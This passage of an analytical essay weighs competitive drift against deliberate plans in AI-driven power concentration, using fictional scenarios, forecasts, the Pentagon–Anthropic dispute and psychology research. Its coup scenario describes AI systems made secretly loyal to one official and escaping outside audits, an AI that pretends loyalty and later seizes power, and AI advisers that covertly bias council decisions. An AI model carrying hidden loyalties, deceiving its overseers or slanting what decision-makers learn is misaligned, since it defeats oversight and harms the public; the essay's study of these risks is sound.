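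Davidson and colleagues describe a fictional case in which these conditions build on each other. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single effort, Project Prometheus, and gives its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, very broad authority. Once the project has AI that can improve itself, Reeves gradually replaces the human researchers with systems that answer only to him, which also removes colleagues who might have objected to his later actions.

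As the project approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, Reeves starts to fear that Pentagon officials will turn it into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He has his AI workforce carry this out, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations test the systems rigorously and find nothing, because the project's abilities far exceed theirs. The armed forces deploy drones, tanks and communication networks that will obey Reeves when he calls on them. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

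Reeves may not have planned to take power from the start. He might have replaced the researchers because AI was faster. His agenda begins, at the latest, when he orders the secret loyalty, because he has then chosen hidden control of future systems as his means, even though he wants to keep them out of the wrong hands. An investigator who saw only the early staffing decisions would probably take him for an ordinary manager, while one who arrived after the coup might wrongly conclude that he had planned it since his appointment.

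The plan works only if several conditions all hold, so it is less likely than its vividness suggests. The government has to leave one person almost unsupervised, the project has to stay far ahead of everyone else, the military has to depend on systems that trace back to the project, and the robots have to be able to overpower any remaining human units. Competing suppliers, or audits by people with equally good AI, could make the plan fail.

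Davidson and colleagues also consider a military command structure that openly gives one leader too much control, an attacker who hacks robots already in service, and a group that quickly builds its own force in secret. Even without military robots, AI could help with older methods, such as producing propaganda or finding weaknesses in a constitution's safeguards.

The plotter's AI might also be misaligned and only pretend to be loyal. It could help the coup succeed and later take power for itself. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup might well succeed temporarily. Misalignment therefore doesn't protect a country from a coup, though it may well shorten the new ruler's time in power.

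Nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind, so there are no cases to study. The best-supported premise is that even dictators have historically needed other people's cooperation. It is less certain that machines can replace that cooperation, especially in physical work. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1, but a cheap robot is of little use to a plotter if it cannot do a soldier's work. Still, this argument depends on less automation than the case for gradual disempowerment does. A coup might need only enough machines to do the work of a few battalions, whereas AI would have to replace people across most of the economy to make the public dispensable.

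### Who is most likely to succeed?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, Stefan Torges estimates a roughly 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both conditions will hold, his estimate implies about a 12 per cent chance of reaching this outcome in that way. Outcomes in which alignment fails would need a separate estimate.

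Most of the risk in Torges's estimate involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. Torges rates these routes lower mainly because the company's own government can notice the threat and is strong enough to act.

In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. An autocrat already faces few checks at home, so the main obstacle is the democracies' lead, which looks considerable. An October 2026 article by Avi Parrack in the same newsletter estimated that America has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. An autocracy would have to obtain far more chips, use them much better or benefit from a slowdown elsewhere.

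The other major route is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. This leader may govern the country with the best AI, but still has to get past courts, a legislature, elections and officials who can refuse. The company also has to agree to help. An alliance makes some of these obstacles easier to overcome, because the company provides AI that can do the work of reluctant officials, and the head of government can hold back agencies that would otherwise stop the company.

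Heads of government also start with legal powers that a company leader lacks. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), Alan Rozenshtein argues that human limitations constrained presidential power even as it expanded, and that AI removes those constraints. For example, a president can't personally check what hundreds of thousands of officials do with an order, but would have less need to check if obedient AI systems carried it out.

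Torges's emphasis on governments is compatible with the view that company leaders are the most likely source of secret loyalties. Company leaders have no right to command an army, so they would have to hide any control over one, while a head of government can openly ask for its obedience and may get it.

Torges's figures have wide ranges and mix gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can make one person's judgements more consistent, but it adds no new evidence. The comparison between routes may be more useful than the totals because it comes with a reason that others can dispute. Davidson and colleagues think a company could hide how capable its AI has become. Anyone who expects a company to be able to do this should probably put the risk from company leaders above 8 per cent.

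### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An alliance between a government and an AI company requires the company's consent, and in 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US government. The company had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dispute from a court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the Pentagon), directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 27 February to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude a significant supply chain risk,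 and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Eastman (2026) reports in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* that the Pentagon's central argument was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential military operations. This is a serious argument, even for people who sympathise with Anthropic, because an elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how its armed forces fight, and Davidson and colleagues themselves warn that a developer might gain control of military AI.

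Anthropic warns in its court petition that the designation gives the government "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even those who have shown no hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic adds that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires. It also argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

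The two prohibited uses are relevant to the coup argument regardless of why Anthropic prohibits them. A government that uses AI for both needs the cooperation of fewer people, whether or not anyone in it intends to abuse that advantage.

On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 procurement law. Two judges found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision and one dissented, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing partly that the decision conflicts with a California federal court's ruling on a parallel designation. By 20 November the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. That day Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels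 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows what a government can do to a supplier that refuses its terms, but it is not by itself evidence of a planned power grab. Officials planning one would want Anthropic's restrictions removed, but so would officials who only wanted to fight wars without asking a supplier's permission, as many defence ministers in a military competition might. The contract language the Pentagon demanded also covers only lawful uses, which excludes a coup, though that limit is weak if the government decides what counts as lawful.

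Anthropic's complaint about punishment does not settle the question either. If the Pentagon did punish a company for refusing a demand, that is serious, but much less so than trying to take control of the state. There could still be a larger plan even though the dispute is public, since elected leaders have sometimes dismantled democracies through steps that looked lawful at the time. Evidence of such a plan would have to come from elsewhere, such as an order that military AI should obey one person even when the law forbids it.

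## How do plans and competitive pressure combine?

An order that military AI must obey one person would be strong evidence of a plan, but it would not explain why the army had such AI. The army might have bought it because a rival army was doing the same. Competition can put far more power within a plotter's reach than the plotter could create alone. It also leaves openings that ambitious people are likely to notice. Most realistic scenarios therefore involve both competition and a plan.

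Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that power grabs may often come at the end of a long, messy process, in institutions so new that today's safeguards against coups don't apply to them. If she had to choose, she would still worry more about powerful people pursuing a strategy than about structural forces alone. She thinks such people will probably exist, because powerful people already act strategically.

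### Three routes to concentrated power

*Extreme power concentration*, which Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, describes three routes to that outcome. In a power grab, someone uses AI to seize control of an institution. Economic forces can make some actors so rich that they can influence institutions or bypass them. Epistemic interference erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and act together in their own interests. A power grab is always deliberate, but the other two routes can be planned or unplanned. For example, the public may lose track of what is happening because officials hide what they are doing or because events move too fast.

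*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) describes an unplanned version of the economic route. If AI lets many people extract everything useful from public information, knowing more than others stops being an advantage, and the gains go to whoever has the capital to act. Investors might then earn the most by pooling their money and leaving decisions to a few people or AI systems.

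A small lead can also grow without anyone protecting it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates this with an economy whose size at time *t* is *e* raised to the power *tⁿ*, where *n* is greater than 1, so the growth rate keeps rising. If *n* is 2 and country A is 0.1 units of time ahead of country B on the same curve, A's economy is 23 per cent larger than B's at time 1, 2.7 times as large at time 5 and 7.5 times as large at time 10. With ordinary exponential growth, where *n* is 1, A would stay about 11 per cent ahead. A's proportional lead widens only while the growth rate keeps rising and B doesn't catch up by copying A's technology.

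Each route makes the others easier. Someone who seizes a government gains its revenue and much of its control over information. Wealth buys political influence, and with advanced AI it would also buy labour much faster, because an owner could pay for more computing power instead of recruiting people. People who can't tell what is going on are less likely to oppose a merger or resist a coup.

Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours an example in which elections continue. Political parties choose candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies, so the candidates tend to be people those companies approve of. Hardly anyone has a job, and the candidate who promises the most generous state payments wins. Voters accept the arrangement because they are getting richer, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

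Hadshar thinks a single route might be enough to produce extreme concentration, though epistemic interference probably wouldn't be enough alone. Nobody has measured how strongly the routes would reinforce each other under advanced AI, and they could also weaken each other. Hadshar acknowledges that people might stop relying on AI advice if it became obviously corrupt. Today's elites would also have good reason to fight anyone who threatened their position. She answers that they may not recognise the threat in time, or may sell their influence for a great deal of money.

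### Four combinations

An actor can exploit a drift that it did not start. Hadshar expects competition between countries to drive the use of military AI, and she worries that armed forces will buy it slowly for years and then suddenly rush, without having learned to vet it properly. A head of state who wants robots that obey him, like the one in the coup argument, could exploit that rush. He could do so even if no AI company were far ahead of the others, because several equally good suppliers could compete for the contract, and a company that refused alone might lose the business to one that accepted.

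An actor can also shape the rules so that competition favours it. Suppose a government requires a safety test that costs $20 million for each new AI model. That is 0.2 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells $10 billion a year, but half for a start-up that sells $40 million. If the large company lobbied for the test to get rid of start-ups, their closure is part of a deliberate agenda, even though ordinary competition drives them out of business. If it lobbied because it thought dangerous models needed expensive tests, their closure is a foreseen side effect.

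In 2017 the economist Luigi Zingales argued that market power gives a firm the means and the motive to gain political power, which it can then use to protect its market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, applies this argument to companies that control chips and other inputs. Many foreign policy experts expect something similar. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report that 75 per cent expect companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. Respondents also named regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them, among their top concerns. The survey records expectations, so it doesn't establish that companies are already writing the rules to suit themselves.

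In other cases, someone wins an unplanned contest and then deliberately entrenches the victory. A company might lead the market because customers prefer its product. Its chief executive might then make government agencies dependent on its systems and use loyal AI to replace the directors and senior staff who could remove him. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define concentration as extreme when an actor acquires power, uses it to disempower most people and makes its position practically irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, because an argument also has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation fail. They might fail because someone deliberately entrenched their position, or because society became unable to function without a company's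 AI, even though nobody intended that.

Finally, fear of a rival's plan can drive a race that nobody wants. Suppose two labs each get 10 if both develop AI slowly. A lab that races gets 6 whatever the other does, and a lab that goes slowly while the other races gets 0. Each lab prefers to go slowly if the other does too, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where carelessness was the better choice whatever the rival did. A lab that puts the chance of the other racing at *p* expects 10(1 − *p*) from going slowly, which is less than 6 once *p* exceeds 0.4. If each lab thinks there is an even chance that the other will race, both will race, and each may take the other's behaviour as proof that its fear was justified. Scholars of international relations call a closely related problem the security dilemma.

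OpenAI's early history shows some of this fear. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. They helped found OpenAI later that year. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Musk warned in 2016 about the progress of Google's lab DeepMind and advised his colleagues to overestimate competitors rather than underestimate them. In July 2017 he sent them an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should add a for-profit company starting in 2018.

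The founders soon feared the same thing from one another. According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk in 2017 that the proposed company could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence (AI that is better than humans at most things). Musk left the board in 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. The attempt to stop one company from dominating AI had helped create two more competitors, OpenAI and xAI.

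These emails do not show that Google planned to take control of anything, or that fear was the founders' only motive. The founders also needed billions of dollars for computing power, and some of them wanted to run the company. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. At the trial in April 2026, Musk testified that Google had had all the money, computers and talent and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The court never decided whose account of the founding was right. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

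### Apex AI and Project Fortress

*Extreme power concentration* includes a fictional scenario in which drift and planning alternate. By 2035, the executives of two companies, Apex AI and Paradox AI, steer every major decision in the US government's AI project. The labels below refer to this outcome, in which the executives rule.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In 2029 Apex builds AI that does AI research as well as human scientists. Rivals, some of them in China, follow within months. | Drift | The companies are competing, and nobody is yet known to want rule by executives. |
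| The government fears that China will overtake it and creates Project Fortress, which puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and lab executives. | Drift | The government centralises AI on purpose, but its aim is to beat China. |
| Apex uses its early lead to get three of the council's nine seats, and it supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. | Probably plan | Apex seeks influence over the council, though perhaps not yet control. |
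| By 2032 AI has replaced many workers, and AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. | Drift, as a foreseen side effect | Employers and officials can see this coming and go ahead for other reasons. |
| The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex and Paradox 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse and Chinese dominance, and the proposal dies. | Plan or drift | It depends on why the council's AI favours Apex. |
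| By 2035 the executives' AI systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members learn. | Plan | The executives use these systems to get the decisions they want. |

Apex is two votes short of a majority on the council, so its control comes from information instead. In the story, the council's AI systems subtly favour Apex, but Hadshar does not explain why. Elsewhere in the article, she notes that AI advisers might favour a company because it trained them to, or because nobody thought carefully about how their training could skew them. If the bias was accidental, the president lost the argument over the merger even though nobody rigged it.

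Without close competitors at home or in China, the government would have little reason to create Project Fortress, and warnings about China couldn't save the merger. The executives could not take over in the way the story describes. But Apex might still take control by another route, since a company without close rivals would have an even larger lead.

In the next case, the rivalry is back but the executives have no plan. They keep their seats but supply honest advisers, and independent experts check those advisers for accidental bias. The president can then judge the merger on its merits, and the executives no longer decide what the rest of the council learns. Nine people would still direct hundreds of millions of AI workers and control most of the tax base in secret, so power may well remain extremely concentrated even though the executives don't rule.

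The effect of preventing the job losses is harder to judge. If most tax revenue still came from people's work, a strike would hurt, and the president would depend less on AI companies. But biased advisers could still mislead the president, and most people in the story support the race with China, so they might not strike. Since the scenario is fiction, these answers are only judgements of plausibility.

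### What "mostly drift" can mean

On this reading, the executives need both the rivalry and the plan to take over as they do in the story. If we credit each cause with everything that would disappear without it, each gets 100 per cent of the outcome, and the shares add up to 200 per cent.

The opposite problem arises when each cause would be enough alone, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the market with four AI firms, suppose that training costs are so high that only four firms can survive, and that the four chief executives have also agreed to drive everyone else out. High costs would keep the market at four firms even if prosecutors broke up the conspiracy, and the conspiracy would keep others out even if costs fell. Removing either cause alone changes nothing, so each gets 0 per cent. We have to remove both to discover that together they explain the whole result.

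Timing can matter as well. If the conspiracy drives out the other firms by 2031, but high costs would have done so by 2040 anyway, the conspiracy caused the concentration, but stopping it would only have delayed the result by nine years.

Causes often change the odds of an outcome without guaranteeing it. These invented figures give the chance that a few executives end up in control:

| | No plan | Plan |
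|---|---|---|
| **Weak competition** | 2% | 4% |
| **Strong competition** | 10% | 40% |

Together, strong competition and a plan raise the chance by 38 percentage points. If we add strong competition first, it contributes 8 points and the plan contributes 30, so competition's share is 21 per cent. If we add the plan first, it contributes 2 points and competition contributes 36, so competition's share is 95 per cent. Game theorists sometimes average over the possible orders, a method called the Shapley value, which here gives competition 58 per cent. This method divides the total consistently, but it does not measure how much prevention would achieve. Weakening competition would cut the risk from 40 per cent to 4, a 90 per cent reduction, and stopping the plan would cut it by 75 per cent.

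Calling this case "mostly drift" might mean that strong competition without a plan is more dangerous than a plan without strong competition, or that weakening competition would reduce the risk more. Both claims are true of these figures. It might also mean that most of the steps were unplanned, but a single planned step can be indispensable.

These comparisons don't measure blame. If the Apex executives rigged the council's advisers, needing a race with China for their plan to succeed doesn't make them less guilty. Officials who ignored warnings about the council could also be seriously at fault, without reducing the executives' guilt.

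## What goes wrong when the two are confused?

An analyst who mistakes competitive drift for a plan will look for a culprit, and removing the culprit may change nothing. A campaign against Anthropic in November 2026, shortly before the company was due to go public, could lead readers into this mistake. *The MisAnthropic Statement* urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". Its signatories said Anthropic warned that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, yet raced to build it first. They also accused the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

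These are claims about what one company is trying to do, and they could be true. But the statement's introduction describes Anthropic's rivals as racing to build superintelligence too. If competition keeps the race going, it would probably continue without Anthropic. The signatories don't claim otherwise, but a reader might conclude from "this company wants power" that stopping the company would stop the race, which is a separate claim.

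One company's restraint may have little effect. After Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a training run, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported a forecasting model's estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate doesn't measure the effect of Anthropic closing, because the company's other research continues during the delay.

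Shutting down a company can make a difference when nobody is ready to replace it. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down*, an older forum post, gives decent odds that nobody would step in if the three closed, because no other major organisation had a solid plan for building artificial general intelligence. On that view, the three companies were worth stopping even if none of them had planned a race. The argument weakens with each serious competitor that enters the field.

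### "If we don't, someone else will"

The opposite mistake is to attribute a deliberate choice to competitive pressure. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, Krueger told Canadian MPs that AI companies build something they fear partly because they think, "If we don't do it, somebody else will." He also listed other motives, including the desire to make a great deal of money and, for some people, the wish to bring a new species into the world. An analyst who considers only the first motive will attribute the companies' behavior entirely to competitive drift.

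The excuse that a rival would do the same thing anyway may not excuse much, even when it is probably true. Suppose a company's project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and if the company withdrew, there would be a 60 per cent chance of a rival running the same project at the same risk. Withdrawing would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 6, so the company is adding 4 percentage points. If the rival's project would carry a 20 per cent risk instead, withdrawing would raise the total to 12 per cent, and the company would be right to stay. The excuse therefore depends on how likely a rival is to step in and how dangerous its project would be.

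Each of three companies may be right that the other two would carry on without it, but if something stopped all three, there might be nobody left to carry on. Krueger told the MPs that people at the companies would like something to defuse the race but generally don't believe it is possible, which he considers a mistake. He argued that the race could not continue at anything like its present pace if nobody could get the huge quantities of chips and energy it requires.

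Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questions whether the companies are under the pressure they describe. People can race even when racing is a bad strategy. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares them to cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing other cities pull is not a good enough reason to pull. Grace says that people use the supposed race to justify imposing heavy burdens on others and giving up on coordination, on the assumption that their rivals can't be persuaded. Both justifications hold only if going fast is in each racer's interest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that it is not, because supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

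Some company leaders defend their decisions as deliberate choices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely. Only the first reason concerns what others would do. He also thinks that the size of the risk depends heavily on developers' choices, and that a responsible company can pull its rivals towards better practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Critics can dispute all of these claims, but they would miss most of them if they treated Anthropic's behaviour as merely a product of competition.

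### Slow changes can be planned

A gradual loss can be planned, but people often use "gradual" as if it meant "unplanned". Kulveit and colleagues may unintentionally encourage this, because the gradual loss they describe needs no plan. The ten-year plot that Hadshar describes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, however, is slow but deliberate. Her forum post *New 80k problem profile* leaves open whether it is better to intervene late, when a power grab is easier to recognise, or early, when it looks more like "the gradual erosion of checks and balances".

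Slow plans are hard to recognise because each step is weak evidence. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a government is planning to escape its checks. Each year the government weakens one of them, perhaps by cutting an inspector's budget or narrowing a court's powers. If there is a plan, such a step has a 90 per cent chance of happening in any year, and if there isn't, 50 per cent. The first step should raise the observer's estimate only to about 9 per cent, but five steps in five years should raise it to about 50 per cent. An observer who explains away each step and starts again from 5 per cent will never notice a plan.

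This calculation assumes that the steps have no innocent cause in common. If a single war or budget crisis explains all five, the later steps add little evidence beyond the first.

### Who loses power and who gains it

People also often confuse all humans losing power with a few humans gaining it at everyone else's expense. Soon after *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, one reader replied on a web forum that its argument better supports the second outcome. The reader agreed that society probably serves human interests partly because it depends on human work and thought. But the reader thought that if AI took over that work, power would be more likely to end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AI systems, than to slip away from everybody.

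The reader thought three conditions would probably hold. Developers would be able to prevent the worst lying by AI systems, no powerful society would give AI systems strong property rights before it could trust their values, and no country would be in a war so desperate that risking humanity's destruction seemed worthwhile. Under these conditions, people would still own the companies that AI ran and receive the profits. Politicians could still replace a system that was obviously making everyone miserable. If the shareholders were supposed to lose as well, the reader wanted to know how they had lost their purchasing power.

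One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three conditions fully broke down. A company can do great harm through ruthless optimisation without lying outright. Shareholders already know little about what their companies do. A chief executive who notices the company causing harm can shut down a department, but can't easily stop something that every competitor is also doing.

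This explains how owners could fail to control what their companies do, but not why they would stop being rich. The paper's comparison with the English aristocracy shows only that one elite can replace another, because the entrepreneurs who displaced the aristocrats were also human. The reader's objection seems strong unless AI systems can keep resources for themselves, with or without a legal right to them.

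Confusing the two outcomes also distorts judgements about intent. Hardly anyone would benefit from a world in which all humans had lost power, so it is reasonable to doubt that anyone is planning one. That doubt doesn't apply to a world in which 20 people hold all the power, since those 20 would have an obvious motive. An analyst who treats the two outcomes as the same may dismiss a real plan by assuming that nobody could want the result.

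### Adding up the risks

The same confusion makes probability estimates hard to interpret. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another participant put about 40 per cent on something "in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. A reader can't tell from that figure how much of the risk involves a plan, or whether the participant expected any humans to remain in charge.

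Separate estimates for each route are more informative, but adding them can count the same futures twice. Suppose, for illustration, that extreme power concentration has a 15 per cent chance of happening through a plan and a 20 per cent chance through drift, and that each figure includes an 8 per cent chance that both are at work. The total risk is then 15 + 20 − 8 = 27 per cent, not 35. That is made up of 7 per cent for plans alone, 12 per cent for drift alone and 8 per cent for both.

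If the routes were independent, the overlap would be 15 per cent of 20 per cent, or 3 per cent, and the total would be 32 per cent. An overlap of 8 per cent means the two tend to occur together, as they would if competition gave plotters more opportunities.

How much prevention would reduce the risk depends on the cases where both causes are present. In those cases, either cause might be enough alone, or the outcome might require both, as in the story of Apex AI. The table shows the risk that would remain if prevention worked perfectly and stopping one cause did not make the other more likely.

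| | Overlap: either cause is enough | Overlap: both causes are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **No prevention** | 27% | 27% |
| **Stop all plans** | 20% | 12% |
| **Stop the drift** | 15% | 7% |

Estimates that rest on different assumptions can't be added, even after correcting for overlap. Torges's estimate, for example, assumes that developers solve the alignment problem. So does the LessWrong overview *Extreme power concentration*, which has the same title as Hadshar's article. Forecasts of takeover by misaligned AI usually concern futures in which developers fail to solve the problem.

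Suppose one researcher puts the risk of extreme power concentration at 20 per cent if alignment is solved, and another puts the risk of AI takeover at 40 per cent if it isn't. Adding the two to get 60 per cent is meaningless because the two conditions can't both hold. Combining the forecasts requires an estimate of how likely developers are to solve alignment. If that chance is 50 per cent, the combined risk is half of 20 plus half of 40, or 30 per cent. If it is 80 per cent, the combined risk is 16 plus 8, or 24 per cent.

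### Do people see intentions too easily?

Some psychologists think that people assume intent by default. In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) tested this with sentences about actions that can be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire". In the first study, participants who had to answer quickly judged significantly more of the actions to be intentional. In the second, participants described the actions in their own words, with no reminder that they might be accidents. They gave more intentional interpretations, even of typical accidents such as breaking a vase. In the third, some participants judged whether actions were intentional and others judged whether they were pleasant. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional actions, which Rosset took as a sign that recognising an accident requires extra thought.

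Later attempts to replicate the central result have mostly failed. In *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones* (2012), time pressure made no difference, and participants responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions than to intentional ones. In an undergraduate thesis, *Are People More Likely to See Actions as Intentional*, Elmore (2025) also failed to replicate the result and counted one success and one failure among the main earlier attempts. The method may be at fault. Researchers have similarly used time pressure to study whether people see purpose in nature, and according to *Does speeded decision-making reveal tacit teleological tendencies?*, hurried participants simply accept more false explanations.

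*Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias* (Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore, 2024) used videos instead of sentences. Participants watched a finger press a key and judged whether the person had pressed it or a hidden mechanism had pulled the finger down. The mechanism had pulled it every time, yet participants judged the movement intentional in 62.5 per cent of trials in a laboratory experiment with 42 people and 61 per cent in an online experiment with 323. Some had to remember up to six digits at the same time. This should have made them see more intent if recognising an accident takes extra thought, but it made no significant difference. People do seem to lean towards intent in such tasks, but the theory that they do so automatically and then correct themselves is in doubt.

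*Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people judged simple, concrete actions to be intentional whatever they knew about the person's state of mind. Judgements about more abstract descriptions of behaviour did not follow this pattern. "Taking over the economy" is a much more abstract description than "moving a finger", so the bias may be weaker in the cases that matter most for arguments about AI.

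The nearest real case is the 2008 financial crisis. Leiser, Bourgeois-Gironde and Benita (2010), in *Human foibles or systemic failure*, collected 1,707 questionnaires from volunteers in several countries, including France, the United States and Russia. The volunteers supported explanations that blamed individuals' moral or intellectual failings more than those that treated the economy as a complex system that moves in cycles. But blaming greedy or foolish bankers does not necessarily mean claiming that anyone planned the crisis, and the volunteers may not be typical of their countries.

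The link between seeing intent and believing in conspiracy theories looks weak. Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, gave students 12 of Rosset's ambiguous sentences and measured their belief in conspiracies. In a sample of 86, students who saw more intent were slightly more likely to believe in conspiracies, with a correlation of 0.22, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in belief. A second sample of 86 gave a similarly weak link, and neither study could show which tendency caused the other.

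Experiments offer only weak support for the common assumption that feeling a loss of control makes conspiracy theories more attractive. Such an effect would matter if AI made people feel powerless. Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt (2020), in *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?*, tried to change people's sense of control in six online studies and found no effect on their beliefs. According to *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a meta-analysis of such experiments found a small effect on belief in specific conspiracies but none on conspiracy belief in general.

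This research gives analysts a reason to check their first impressions, but not to dismiss an accusation. Even someone who sees plots everywhere will sometimes be right, and none of these experiments can show whether a particular AI company is plotting.

### When structural language helps the powerful

An analyst who overcorrects toward structural explanations may end up protecting the people with the most influence. After the 2008 crisis, some official reports on the failed British banks assessed whether the bankers' decisions had been reasonable by the standards of 2007. The bankers had helped to lower those standards by knowingly moving away from stricter ones they could still remember. The Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, accepted that the managers and board of the Royal Bank of Scotland had made poor decisions but found no legal grounds to punish them.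 Although the crisis had structural causes, a bank's chief executive had choices that a junior clerk did not.

According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers at AI companies increasingly see a race that they can't safely slow on their own, and they want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. This structural explanation may be accurate, but it also suits them, because it lets them continue while making others responsible for stopping.

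Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a signatory of the statement against Anthropic, offers a way to separate describing competitive pressure from using it as an excuse. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his forum name, So8res (2026), he says he is unsure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because one could do so more safely than the competition. But he is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to "change the circumstances". If competition really traps a company, its leaders have every reason to support rules that would free all the companies at once. Leaders who blame competition while lobbying against such rules help maintain the pressure they complain about, unless they have good reason to think the rules would fail.

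### A scramble for power

Warnings about plots can themselves be dangerous. Hadshar warns in *Extreme power concentration*, her article for 80,000 Hours, that if everyone thinks everyone else is trying to consolidate power, people may try to seize it first. The game in which two labs choose whether to race shows how this could happen. Each lab goes slowly unless it puts the chance of the other racing above 40 per cent. If a warning about secret ambitions raises both labs' estimates from 30 to 50 per cent, both race. The warning would then have caused the behaviour it described, even if neither lab had such ambitions before.

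Hadshar does not document a case in which talk of AI power grabs has had this effect. The closest example is the founding of OpenAI, where fear of a rival was one motive among several.

Publicity could also give ambitious people ideas or encourage those who expect to benefit to organise against safeguards. Even a successful safeguard may only move the danger. Closer government oversight of AI companies, for example, would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for officials to do so. Hadshar therefore prefers work that is hard to misuse, such as transparency measures and audits of AI systems, over detailed accounts of how someone might take over.

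She also suggests less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". This may calm rivals, but "power concentration" covers both drift and deliberate agendas, so readers are more likely to confuse them. A writer who uses the milder phrase still has to say whether they think anyone is planning the outcome, because leaving out good evidence of a plan would mainly help the planners.

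## What evidence can tell them apart?

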